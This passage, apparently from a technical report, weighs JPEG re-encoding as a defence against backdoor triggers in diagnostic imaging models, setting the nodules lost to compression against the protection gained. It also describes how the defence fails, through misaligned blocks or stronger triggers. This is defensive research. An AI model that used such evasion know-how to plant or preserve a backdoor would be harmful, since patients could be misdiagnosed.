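Regulators treat the system as a whole. According to Mayer and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration classifies slide-scanning systems as Class II devices, which need special controls, and European rules usually put them in Class C when laboratories use them for diagnosis. The College of American Pathologists recommends revalidating the entire system after any modification, which would include adding a re-encoding step in front of a diagnostic model, even one with no visible effect. David similarly argues that archives should return exactly what the scanner acquired, because the approval covers those images.

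### Security gain against lost detail

The nodule study gives a rough estimate of how many detections strong compression loses. At 50:1, the software missed 13 of the 188 nodules it had previously found, or 7%. Even if re-encoding blocked every attack, it would save more nodules than it lost only if a backdoor would otherwise have hidden more than 7% of them. An attacker targeting a few patients would hide far fewer, and hiding that many would risk discovery. At 10:1, the break-even point is about 2%, but the loss used to calculate it may be due to chance.

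It is unclear how much protection 10:1 compression would give. In the JPEG tests, fine triggers disappeared and coarse ones often survived, but medical archives often use wavelet codecs, which discard detail differently.

The trade-off is better for pathology slides that a scanner has saved as JPEGs. Their DCT coefficients already lie at or near multiples of the scanner's quantisation steps, so compressing a slide again with the same steps and the same grid of blocks undoes any later change smaller than half a step.

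With the standard JPEG brightness table at quality 80, the quantization step is 6 for the coefficient that sets a block's average brightness and 40 for the one that sets its finest pattern. Re-encoding would therefore erase changes of up to nearly 3 in the first and nearly 20 in the second, minus a small margin for pixel rounding. It would remove almost no diagnostic detail, because the first compression had already removed what the second one would. The method fails if a converter has stitched or cropped the image between the two compressions, because the blocks no longer line up. An attacker who knows the step sizes can also defeat it by making the trigger stronger.

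A hospital that has kept the scanner's original file can do better by giving the model that file. It can also compare the original with the current version, which reveals any change to the pixels, however faint. This does not help with slides from outside contributors, because the hospital never had their originals. For those slides, it can re-encode a separate copy for the model and leave the archived image unchanged for the pathologist.
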